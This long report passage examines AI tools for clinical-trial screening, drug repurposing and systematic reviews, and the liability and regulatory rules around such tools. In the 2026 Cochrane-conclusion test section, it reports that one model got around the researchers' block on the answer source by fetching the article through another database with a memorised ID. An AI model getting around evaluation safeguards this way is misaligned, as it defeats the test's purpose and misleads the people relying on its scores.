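When RECTIFIER accepts an unsuitable patient, staff can catch the error in the next review, and a clinician normally makes a final check before enrolment. The mistake wastes a few minutes. When it rejects a suitable patient, nobody opens the chart again or calls the patient, who has no way of knowing about the trial. That could be a serious loss for someone with cancer who has run out of standard treatments.

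In the accuracy study, elusion was about 22% for RECTIFIER (90 of the 416 patients it rejected were eligible) and 28% for the staff (115 of 405). Both rates were high partly because 77% of the patients in the test were eligible. The researchers could calculate them only because an expert had also read the rejected charts. In the randomised trial, staff reviewed only the charts that RECTIFIER accepted, and the hospital's account includes no figure for how many of the patients it rejected were eligible.

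The Cleveland test also could not reliably measure how many matching patients the system missed. If about 3% of patients matched the study, judging by the 46 suggestions, a random sample of 100 would contain only about three matching patients. A hospital would learn more by having experts read a larger sample of rejected charts. At the 37 minutes per chart in the cancer study, reading 100 charts would take about 62 hours, a reasonable amount of work for checking a system that screens thousands of people.

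Staff miss patients too, and in the heart-failure study they missed more than RECTIFIER did. But software can repeat the same mistake on every chart, which is less likely with several people because they tend to make different mistakes. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification in clinical breast cancer trials* describes a test on 124 cases, in which 19 patients qualified for at least one trial. At least one doctor identified 18 of the 19. ChatGPT's recall ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the trial, although it was good at rejecting unsuitable patients for every trial. A hospital that looked only at the patients ChatGPT accepted might not notice that it was finding nobody for a particular trial.

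Many wrong exclusions come from gaps in the record. CancerNetwork describes a study of cancer trial matching in which missing structured data accounted for 28% of errors, and often led the system to reject patients whose notes implied, but did not state, that they met a criterion. Ambiguous or negated wording caused another 18%. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, which pools results from many studies, reports that these tools find on average 80% of the facts in patient records that bear on eligibility.

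### Differences between groups of patients

If screening software missed eligible patients at random, recruitment would be slower, but the trial's results would still apply to the same kinds of people. But if it missed some groups more often than others, the trial could enroll too few people from those groups to show whether the treatment works for them.

Unlu and colleagues warned that the software might make more mistakes with people who see doctors less often, or whose notes reflect a doctor's prejudice, but they did not examine this in the accuracy study. In the randomised trial, the researchers found no significant differences between the two methods in the race, ethnicity or gender of enrolled patients.

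This is weak reassurance because so few people enrolled. If a minority group had made up 4 of the 19 patients in the manual group and 3 of the 35 in the AI-assisted group, its share would have fallen from 21% to 9%, but the difference would not have been statistically significant. The analysis also covered only people who had passed screening and agreed to join. Researchers would have to compare the software's recall for each group, using charts that experts had also read, to find out whether it wrongly excludes some groups more often.

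The query excluded some patients even earlier. The registered plan required a recorded diagnosis of heart failure, a heart-function measurement and a visit to the hospital group, all of which are less likely for people with poor access to care. Because the query ran before random assignment, it removed the same kinds of people from both groups, so comparing the groups could not reveal the loss.

### Whether faster enrolment shortens trials

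Unlu said that AI could cut the time needed to fill a trial by almost half. Enrolling patients at 1.79 times the rate throughout would take 44% less time, but the hospital would need enough eligible patients to keep up that pace, and enough navigators and clinicians to deal with them.

Enrolment is also only part of a trial. COPILOT-HF's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah, lists an enrolment period of two years and a last measurement at six months. Cutting enrolment time by 44% would shorten the whole trial from 30 months to about 19, or by 35%. If the researchers had to follow patients for five years, the same cut would shorten the trial by only 13%.

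Nobody has yet shown such a saving in practice. In COPILOT-HF, which finished in June 2025, both screening methods supplied patients to the same trial, so neither has its own completion date. The researchers wrote only that faster screening "may lead to faster trial completion". At Cleveland Clinic, the seven patients found with AI took the site past its target of 16, but it had signed up ten in the three months before it began using the system. At that pace it would have reached the target in about two more months, though recruitment often slows once staff have found the most obvious candidates.

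There is no direct evidence of better trial results either. Faster recruitment could save trials that would otherwise close with too few patients to give a clear answer, and better screening could exclude people whose other illnesses would confuse the findings. To test this, researchers would have to assign whole trials or hospitals to different screening methods and compare how many trials finish, when they finish and whom they enrol. A review that Parikh co-wrote, *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials* (Villa, Eadie and colleagues, 2026), was still calling for rigorous prospective validation in August 2026.

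## Mining the medical literature for drugs and systematic reviews

The medical literature contains millions of papers, far more than anyone can read. Researchers use text-mining systems to search it for new uses of existing drugs, and to gather all the studies on a medical question into a systematic review. These systems are meant to work from the papers themselves, whereas IBM's Watson for Oncology displayed articles beside recommendations that doctors had supplied. A bad idea for a drug will usually fail in a trial before many patients take it, but an error in a systematic review can go straight into the guidelines that doctors follow.

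### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist who was not a doctor, proposed without doing any experiments that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes lose blood flow in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, explains that he began by searching for papers on Raynaud's, a few of which reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff. He then looked through papers on those properties of blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He compared the titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*.

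Both halves of the argument had already been published, but Raynaud's researchers and fish oil researchers did not read or cite each other's work. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* reports that Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge" and describes his general method. If one set of papers links A to B, and a separate set links B to C, then A may affect C.

Fish oil might not help people with Raynaud's, because thick blood could be a result of the condition rather than a cause, or because the oil could thin the blood too little. In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues published a small double-blind trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people who had Raynaud's on its own, but not for those who had it because of another illness.

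The method also produces far more ideas than anyone can test, because a common B, such as inflammation, links thousands of things. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes software that listed everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's and ranked the results by the number of shared links. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more elaborate ranking put it 1,512th. A laboratory that checked one candidate a week from the top of the first list would have needed almost 20 years to reach it. This is not quite a fair test of Swanson's idea, because he did the hard part, choosing which connections to pursue, himself and not from a ranked list.

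### BenevolentAI's search for a COVID-19 drug

The London company BenevolentAI used the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. It had built a knowledge graph, a network in which each point is a drug, protein, disease or biological process and each line is a relationship between two of them. Some relationships came from existing databases, and software extracted others from papers. If a sentence in a paper states that a drug blocks a protein, the software adds a line marked "inhibits" between the two. If it misses a "not" in the sentence, it adds a false line.

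In January 2020 the company's scientists added relationships from recent coronavirus papers, including which human proteins the virus exploits. Encyclopedia.pub describes the search that followed as a back-and-forth between the scientists and the software. The scientists set the goal of finding an approved drug that would both calm the "cytokine storm", the runaway immune response behind many early deaths, and hinder infection. They wanted an approved drug because it could enter large trials within weeks, Peter Richardson of BenevolentAI said in The Medicine Maker's *Intelligent Repurposing*.

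They concentrated on AAK1, a human protein that helps control how cells engulf material from outside, one way a virus can get in. In a letter to *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020, they reported that the graph contained 378 drugs and other compounds that inhibit AAK1. Doctors could already prescribe 47 of them, and six had a strong effect on the protein. Some of the six were cancer drugs, which the scientists rejected because of their side effects and the high doses needed. They chose baricitinib, Eli Lilly's drug for rheumatoid arthritis, which also blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that pass on inflammatory signals.

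After people had decided what to look for, the graph narrowed the field from hundreds of compounds to a handful, and people then made the final choice on medical grounds.

Laboratory work supported part of the reasoning. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients* (2020) confirmed that baricitinib binds strongly to AAK1 and reported that it reduced infection in small clusters of human liver cells. The paper also described patients who recovered after taking the drug, but it had no comparison group to show how many would have recovered without it.

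### What the trials proved

Three large randomised trials then tested baricitinib in hospital patients:

| Trial | Patients | Recovery or worsening | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Median recovery in 7 days, against 8 | 5.1% against 7.8% (not significant) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 27.8% got worse or died, against 30.5% (not significant) | 8% against 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Main outcome was death | 12% against 14% |

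In ACTT-2, all patients also received the antiviral drug remdesivir. When the first results came out in September 2020, BenevolentAI (2020) announced that the trial had validated its hypothesis. At that point there was evidence that the drug shortened recovery by one day, but nobody had shown that it saved lives. The Hospitalist reported that US regulators still authorised the combination that November for hospital patients who needed extra oxygen or a ventilator.

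Evidence on deaths came later. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal of stopping patients from getting worse, but deaths fell by about two-fifths. In RECOVERY, which was much larger, they fell by 13%, or roughly one fewer death for every 80 patients treated. When the RECOVERY researchers pooled nine trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, with nearly 12,000 patients, deaths fell by about a fifth, so the benefit is real but much smaller than COV-BARRIER alone suggested.

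The trials established that baricitinib works, but they did not test why. It probably helps mainly by calming inflammation, because the steroid dexamethasone and the arthritis drug tocilizumab also reduced deaths in RECOVERY, and neither is known for blocking AAK1. Doctors chose both of those drugs without a knowledge graph. They might have chosen baricitinib without one too, since Chinese doctors began testing ruxolitinib, another drug that blocks JAK1 and JAK2, in the same month as the *Lancet* letter. The evidence from patients is much weaker for the antiviral effect, the more original part of the proposal.

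Even so, BenevolentAI deserves more credit than a company that explains a success afterwards, because it published a specific prediction before any trial had reported results, and the drug turned out to save lives. The graph seems to have helped experts find a good candidate quickly.

BenevolentAI's success with baricitinib did not carry over to its own drugs. The company joined the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2022. In April 2023 it reported that its eczema treatment, BEN-2293, was safe but no better than a placebo at reducing itching or inflammation. The following month it announced plans to cut up to 180 jobs, about half its staff, and in 2025 it left the exchange and merged with a private company, Osaka Holdings. One eczema trial is weak evidence about knowledge graphs in general, because most new drugs fail however people find them. But baricitinib was an easier case than a new drug,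 because Eli Lilly had already shown that it was safe enough to sell and could already manufacture it.

### How a systematic review works

A single trial can mislead, as the difference between COV-BARRIER and RECOVERY shows. Doctors therefore rely on systematic reviews, which combine all the good studies on a question. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes how these reviews are done. The best-known producer of them is Cochrane, an international network of researchers. A review often takes more than a year, so some of its evidence can be out of date by the time it is published.

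A team conducting a systematic review first writes a protocol that sets the question and the rules for including studies. It then searches several databases with combinations of terms, such as "magnesium" together with either "migraine" or "headache". Language models can suggest terms and write these queries. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that does both and then runs the search. Review searches are deliberately broad, so they return thousands of irrelevant papers.

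During screening, the reviewers remove those papers, first by reading titles and abstracts and then by reading the full text of the rest. Ideally, two people do this separately and then resolve any disagreements. ReviewPilot gives each abstract one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", and keeps the uncertain ones for a full reading.

The reviewers then extract data from each study, such as the number of patients and the number who died. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research that found errors in around 15% of the data items in published reviews, though most are minor. ReviewPilot has the model supply a quotation and page number for each value, and marks the value "verified" if the quotation appears in the paper. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this check proves only that the quoted words are in the paper. ReviewPilot could still mark a value "verified" if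 the model correctly quoted the number of deaths in the placebo group but entered it for the treatment group.

The team then assesses each study's risk of bias, asking, for instance, whether patients knew which treatment they were getting and whether many dropped out. Language models can answer these questions too, but their answers are hard to grade because experienced reviewers often disagree. Finally, the team combines the results statistically and writes its conclusions.

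Software has helped with parts of systematic reviews for years. In a 2022 survey that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, 89% of 253 people who work on reviews and guidelines had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Many had also stopped using a tool, and the biggest obstacle was not knowing how well it performed.

### The otto-SR study

In June 2025, Cao and colleagues reported in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* that their system, otto-SR, had reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all, in two days. They estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years.

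otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes the workflow. A user uploads the results of a database search, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. The system can therefore recover a study that human screeners overlooked, but not one that the search failed to retrieve.

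The researchers compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers before trying it on the Cochrane reviews:

| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | Same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that the screener correctly rejects. Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 100 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would miss 3 of the eligible papers and wrongly accept 208 others, while people would miss 18 and wrongly accept 188. Finding 15 more eligible studies easily justifies reading 20 more irrelevant papers.

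The researchers scored screening against the original reviews' final decisions. If the original reviewers had missed an eligible study that otto-SR found, this counted as an error by otto-SR, so its true specificity may be a little higher. For data extraction, people judged the original reviewers' entries without knowing where each answer came from, which is better than assuming that the published review was right.

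In the test on the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR processed 146,276 search results. A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* states that two people reviewed every discrepancy with the original reviews. After those checks, otto-SR had 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the additional studies may be newer than the original reviews, since the test also updated those reviews. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero eligible studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the usual method of calculation, the upper figure means that three of the 12 reviews each lost at least one study.

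The new data changed the statistical significance of the main result in three reviews. Two gained a significant effect and one lost it.

### Objections to the two-day claim

The human screeners missed a surprisingly high 18% of eligible studies. That is worse than the 13% risk usually quoted for one person screening abstracts alone, yet Cao, in a conference abstract of May 2026, says the comparison was with "traditional dual human workflows". Elicit, which sells a competing tool, puts two human reviewers at 98% sensitivity, apparently for full texts. Elicit has a commercial interest in its choice of baseline, and the figures may cover different stages of screening. But if experienced reviewers miss far fewer than 18%, otto-SR's advantage could disappear. The result for extraction is easier to believe, because an error rate of 20% is not far from the 15% found in published reviews.

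The comparison of two days with 12 work-years is also uneven. If reading an abstract takes half a minute, two people could each screen all 146,276 results in a combined 2,440 hours, or about 1.4 work-years. Most of the 12 years must therefore have gone to other work, some of which otto-SR did not do, such as writing the protocol and the finished review. It reproduced only each review's primary analysis, while a Cochrane review usually covers several outcomes. The two days presumably also exclude the time people spent on the discrepancies.

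Checking only the discrepancies would also miss any error that the original authors and otto-SR both made, such as overlooking the same study or miscopying a figure in the same way. The Manipal study of Watson had the same weakness.

The language models' training data may also have contained the published Cochrane reviews, with their lists of included studies. That could make the reviews easier to reproduce, but it would not explain how otto-SR found studies missing from them.

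The researchers have moderated some of their claims. In the original abstract, they wrote that language models could conduct reviews "autonomously" with "superhuman performance". In the revised abstract, they drop both phrases and the two-day figure, and state that people verified the data behind the new results. They kept the two-day figure and "superhuman performance" in the conference abstract. Because people checked every discrepancy, the study is good evidence that software can find studies that reviewers missed, but not that it can replace the reviewers.

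### Why one missed study can matter

Recall counts every study equally, but a systematic review does not. When reviewers pool results, they usually give more weight to more precise studies, which tend to be the larger ones. In the simplest method:

Weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

Pooled result = sum of (weight × result) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose ten trials measure how many days a drug takes off an illness. Nine are small, and together they suggest a benefit of 1.2 days. The tenth is large and finds no benefit:

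| Trials included | Days saved | Standard error | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small trials | 1.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| One large trial | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| All ten | 0.6 | 0.35 | 8 | −0.1 to 1.3 |

A system that missed only the large trial would have 90% recall, but the review would report a significant benefit twice as large as it should. With all the trials included, the results suggest the drug may not work at all. Missing one of the small trials instead would change the estimate only from 0.60 to about 0.56 days, if the small trials had similar results.

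A test of screening software should therefore report the recall, which studies the software missed, and how missing them affected the pooled results. Tests of data extraction should likewise report the individual errors and their effects, because one wrong digit in the number of deaths can change the results more than twenty small rounding errors.

### Tests of other systems in 2026

Studies published in 2026 found lower and less consistent recall than the otto-SR study did:

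| Subject of the reviews | Model | Recall in screening |
|---|---|---|
| Five reviews of treatments and costs | Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–100% |
| Same five reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 77–89% |
| Two topics in liver disease | Several steps using language models | 82–93% |
| Emergency department overcrowding | Llama 4 Scout | 80% |
| Same review | Llama 3.3 | 67.5% |

The five reviews tested in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* had only 20 to 70 eligible studies each. In a review with 20 eligible studies, 90% recall means losing two. Llama 3.1 and Gemini still removed between 62% and 97% of the papers that people would otherwise have had to read. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* was stricter, concluding that neither model it tested was accurate enough to exclude papers without human involvement.

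*Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, the liver study, found that language models screened well but were weaker at writing the review. Their screening recall of 82% to 93% passed the 80% threshold the researchers had set in advance, though that threshold allows a system to miss one eligible study in five.

Most of these models were old by 2026, and current ones may do better. But the same model did better on some reviews than on others, so a good average doesn't guarantee a good result on a new question.

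The accuracy of data extraction varies even more. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, compared two OpenAI models with a human review of 536 papers. GPT-4.1 was 78% accurate and GPT-5.0 was 82% accurate. Accuracy on individual items ranged from 32% to 100% and was lowest on complex or subjective ones, so a team that knew only the 82% average might trust the software with the items it handles worst. Mistakes in the human review may explain part of the disagreement.

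Xue and colleagues tested ReviewPilot against expert reviews of infectious diseases. It scored 0.776 for screening and 0.788 for extraction on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, better than the two alternatives they ran. However, they had refined the screening method using scores on the same data, so results might be lower on new reviews.

The most demanding test gave the AI systems no fixed list of search results. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and had eight AI systems search the web and write conclusions. The researchers blocked the systems from opening the review behind each question or anything published after it. Software then split each conclusion into single facts and compared them with the Cochrane review.

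The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Scores were 0.02 to 0.17 higher when the systems could look up the published answer. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the block by requesting a Cochrane article from another database, using an identification number it had memorised. The researchers closed the loophole, but the episode shows that a test on published reviews can easily end up measuring whether a system can find or remember the answer. Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors, were among the consumer products that scored only 0.36 to 0.52 even with the answers available, and some of their conclusions contradicted the reviews.

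The two-thirds of the best system's statements that counted against it may include true ones, because the scoring penalised any statement that the Cochrane review did not support. Two medical experts agreed on only 69% of those judgments. The systems may also have lacked access to papers behind paywalls. Their task was much harder than otto-SR's, because they had to find the studies, weigh them and reach a conclusion without help. Language models seem considerably better at sorting papers under fixed rules than at deciding what the evidence as a whole means.

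### Cochrane's position on responsible use

Cochrane allows its authors to use AI if they can show that it will not weaken the review. It set out this position in autumn 2025 in a joint statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (Flemyng et al., 2025). Under the statement, authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and a person must oversee its use. Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies or how biased it is. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain why it suits the review, and declare any interest in it. They generally do not need to report using AI to correct spelling.

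The statement supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). Cochrane explains that the March 2026 edition sorts uses of AI by task. For example, reviewers may use AI agents to explore a subject early on, but not for the formal search. A person has to check any protocol that a model drafts. For some other uses, a team must first measure the tool's performance within its own review. This last requirement is sensible given how much recall varied in the 2026 tests, but it reduces the time saved, because the team has to screen enough papers by hand to find a reasonable number of eligible ones.

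Flemyng and colleagues also suggest using AI as an extra check on human screening. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If a model that misses 10% of eligible studies also screened the abstracts, and the team excluded only the papers that both rejected, the risk would fall to 1.3%, provided the person's and the model's mistakes were unrelated. A vague abstract may mislead both, so the real improvement would be smaller. The person would save no time on screening, but the review would probably be better.

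Cochrane is running its own comparison, called CESAR, on 10 to 15 updates of its reviews. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes how CESAR randomly assigns tools to tasks and compares human work with partly and fully automated work. Cochrane chose two products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. It shortlisted otto-SR but did not select it. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, has invested in Nested Knowledge.

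CESAR deals with several weaknesses of earlier tests. It measures the time from starting a task to having a checked result, and it follows errors through to the pooled results. It will drop a screening tool whose sensitivity is below 80%, or whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 95%. In a small sample, a tool can easily avoid the second condition. A tool that found 17 of 20 eligible studies would have a sensitivity of 85% and an interval from about 62% to 97%, so it could stay in the study. For data extraction, Cochrane will drop a tool if more than 3% of its entries contain a major error, meaning one that could lead to a wrong conclusion.

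Cochrane said in its September 2026 methods report that it expected findings from CESAR later that year. It has added a section to all its reviews for authors to disclose their use of AI.

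## Who is responsible when a system makes an error

When a text-mining system makes an error, the professional who used it or that person's employer is usually held responsible, and the supplier seldom pays. The rules come from the professional duties of lawyers and clinicians, the powers of courts, consumer and product law, and the regulation of medical devices and AI. Even together, these rules leave some errors that nobody has to look for or pay for.

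### Lawyers' duties

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing duties of competence, candour and supervision apply to AI. To be competent, a lawyer must understand a tool well enough to judge how much checking its output needs. Candour requires lawyers not to make false statements to a court and to correct any they have made. Supervision requires senior lawyers to set rules for using AI and make sure their staff are trained, so a partner may be responsible for a citation that an assistant didn't check.

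The amount of checking needed depends on the task. Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested software on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate can use it to summarise a larger set without rereading every contract. That is sensible, but the opinion gives no sample size. If a lawyer tests 20 summaries and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 14%.

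In June 2025, the High Court in England considered two cases of false citations together in *Ayinde*. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had used AI for the research, and the client's solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court decided that written guidance was not enough and called on heads of chambers (groups of barristers) and managing partners to take practical measures.

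Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything issued in their name, under judicial guidance updated in October 2025. Lawyers who use AI responsibly don't generally have to declare it, but a judge may ask them to confirm that they have checked their citations.

These duties protect courts better than clients. A professional body can discipline a careless lawyer, but a client who wants compensation usually has to sue and prove that the case would probably have gone better without the error.

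### What courts can control

Courts can act before a case is over. A lawyer who signs a discovery response in a US federal court certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, which need not have been perfect. If the inquiry was not reasonable, the judge can order new searches or impose penalties. Judges can also reject filings, refuse to pay lawyers, as in *Farris*, or overturn officials' decisions.

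But someone first has to notice the error, which is much harder for a missed document than for a false citation. In UK criminal cases, the planned protocol on disclosure tools could help if it gives the defence enough detail about how the search worked. Other errors never reach a court, such as the wrongful exclusion of a patient from a clinical trial.

### Negligence and the signed note

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the clinician or hospital owed a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused harm by doing so. The same test applies when AI drafts the clinical note. A doctor who signs the draft adopts it as the record of the consultation and cannot easily blame the software. *Who audits the AI scribe?* (Fairweather, 2026) reports that regulators, professional bodies and doctors' defence organisations agree that the signing clinician and the organisation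 using the scribe remain liable.

A doctor who signs a false note is not automatically negligent. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did, and whether that practice has a logical basis. There is little established practice for AI-drafted notes. Fairweather points out that nobody has specified how many notes to check, what to check them against, or what error rate is acceptable.

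Ordinary audits of clinical notes are a poor way to find serious errors. They check whether a note has a date, an author and a plan, and a note describing an examination that never happened can pass these checks. They are also small, often covering five to ten records per clinician each year. If 5% of a doctor's notes contain a serious error, an audit of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them.

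Patients may also fail to prove causation. Suppose a doctor signs a note with an invented aspirin allergy, like the one Fox and colleagues found, and two years later a hospital withholds aspirin during a heart attack and the patient dies. In ISIS-2, a large trial published in 1988, 11.8% of patients without aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 9.4% of those who received it. Aspirin would have saved only about one in five of the patients who died without it. The error made death more likely, but English courts normally require proof that the patient would more likely than not have survived without the error, so on these figures alone the family would lose.

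Doctors in the English health service rarely pay damages themselves, because their employers or state schemes cover most claims. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes liability for AI as "largely uncharted". It warns that liability may default to the hospital trust or primary care provider if nobody can establish who else is at fault, or if the supplier has too little insurance. The trust's duty is non-delegable, so it stays responsible for work it hands to others, though it can still sue the supplier.

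### When checking removes the saving

A doctor who has just seen a patient can check much of a draft from memory, but checking it against the transcript takes far longer. At 150 spoken words a minute, a ten-minute conversation contains 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read. The evaluation behind NHS England's campaign found savings of two to three minutes per consultation, so reading every transcript would take three to four minutes more than the scribe saved.

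People checking a summary of a long hospital record or a stranger's file cannot rely on memory and have to read the source. If an employer requires this but allows no time for it, staff will probably check less than they should, and the rule will mainly determine who is blamed for errors.

The duty to check a system's output is more practical where there is little to check or where an error would have very serious consequences. For example, a lawyer can read every case cited in a brief. Under Opinion 512, lawyers who bill by the hour can charge for that time, so the client pays for the checking but can still benefit if the whole job takes less time.

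Where full checking is impractical, organisations can check random samples. If a hospital produced 10,000 AI-drafted notes a month, spending ten minutes checking each would take 1,667 hours, while checking a random 300 would take 50. If none of the 300 signed notes contained a serious error, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The hospital would learn whether its doctors' reviews were working, though the sample would not correct errors in the other 9,700 notes.

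NHS England tells organisations to audit notes and to collect their monitoring data independently of the supplier. Auditors need something to compare the notes with, but Fairweather reports that official guidance allows organisations to delete recordings after the doctor signs the summary, unless they keep them to monitor safety and accuracy. Deletion protects patients' privacy but destroys the best evidence of who made a mistake.

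### Misleading claims and defective products

Consumer law mainly deals with what suppliers promise. Texas used it against Pieces Technologies, and the US Federal Trade Commission used it against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Such cases discourage exaggeration, but a supplier that promises little is much less likely to face one, even if its software often fails.

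Product liability law can help injured people because they have to prove only that a defective product harmed them, not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Suppliers cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. In some cases, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

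Suppliers may argue that a wrong summary is bad information rather than a defective product. The EU's Court of Justice drew that distinction in 2021, when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The argument is weaker for software that processes a patient's own records, but the question is unsettled. The EU's product liability directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost lawsuit or a wrongly refused asylum claim. Great Britain still relies on a 1987 Act, and it is unclear whether software supplied online counts as a product under it.

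### When software counts as a medical device

Device regulation can prevent harm by requiring manufacturers to show that a product is safe before they sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has excluded software for administrative support and electronic patient records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Congress also excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its latest guidance on the subject, explains them:

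| The software must | Example that would fail |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Software that interprets gene sequences |
| Display or analyse accepted medical information | Advice based on sources that nobody can verify |
| Support a professional's decision without directing it | Treatment advice given directly to patients |
| Let the professional review the basis of its advice | Software for urgent decisions that leave no time for review |

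Software that summarises patient records or matches them to published research can avoid regulation. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

By these criteria, Watson for Genomics would probably be a device today, because it analysed lists of genetic changes, which the FDA treats as patterns. Watson for Oncology offered graded treatment options based on ordinary patient details, which the FDA allows in software that is not a device. But to keep it from being a device, IBM would also have had to let doctors review the basis for each recommendation, which Watson could not always provide.

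The requirement that software show the basis for its advice is partly a safeguard against automation bias. It works better against bad advice than against omissions, which users may not be able to detect from the stated reasons. The FDA recommends that software not leave out material information, but it does not check this before sale if the product is not a medical device.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but apparently none that used generative AI, which produces new text or images. In August the FDA asked for comments on possible ways to regulate generative AI devices, including tests loosely modelled on the training and assessment of doctors.

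The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published its current position on AI scribes on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only produces transcripts, summaries, draft letters or suggested codes for a clinician to review. It is a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

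A maker's marketing can also determine whether a product counts as a medical device. The MHRA gives an example of two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a device only because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer does not exempt a product if its maker makes medical claims elsewhere. A scribe designed to suggest diagnoses falls under the device rules, but one that invents a diagnosis by accident can remain outside them, because unintended output does not by itself change a product's purpose.

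*Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, welcomes the clarity of the MHRA's rule. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and trusts, and that regulators may treat similar products differently because of their marketing. The MHRA's own example confirms the point about marketing, although the rule also gives companies a reason not to advertise unproven medical benefits. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a further objection, that doctors are not trained to assess the accuracy of these products.

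Fairweather adds that most makers of scribes now have no legal duty to monitor their products after sale, though such monitoring is how manufacturers normally detect declining performance. Suppliers to the health service must still meet a clinical safety standard, but they certify themselves for the national register of scribes, and NHS England only carries out preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

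In the EU, software intended for diagnosing or treating individual patients is also a medical device, and software that provides information for those decisions generally needs an independent assessment. The status of AI scribes is less clear. The consultancy 8fold Governance calls the EU position "even more muddled than in the UK" in its *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026*.

### The EU AI Act

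The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if it needs an independent assessment under device law. Other systems are high-risk because of their use, which must appear in a list called Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest these results:

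| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Lawyer's research or drafting assistant | Not high-risk |
| Judge's search engine for case law | Generally not high-risk |
| Tool that suggests precedents to a judge from the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Police or prosecution document search | Not high-risk as a tool for evaluating evidence |
| Tool that looks for contradictions affecting an asylum seeker's credibility | High-risk |
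| Neutral summary of an asylum interview | Exempt as preparatory work |

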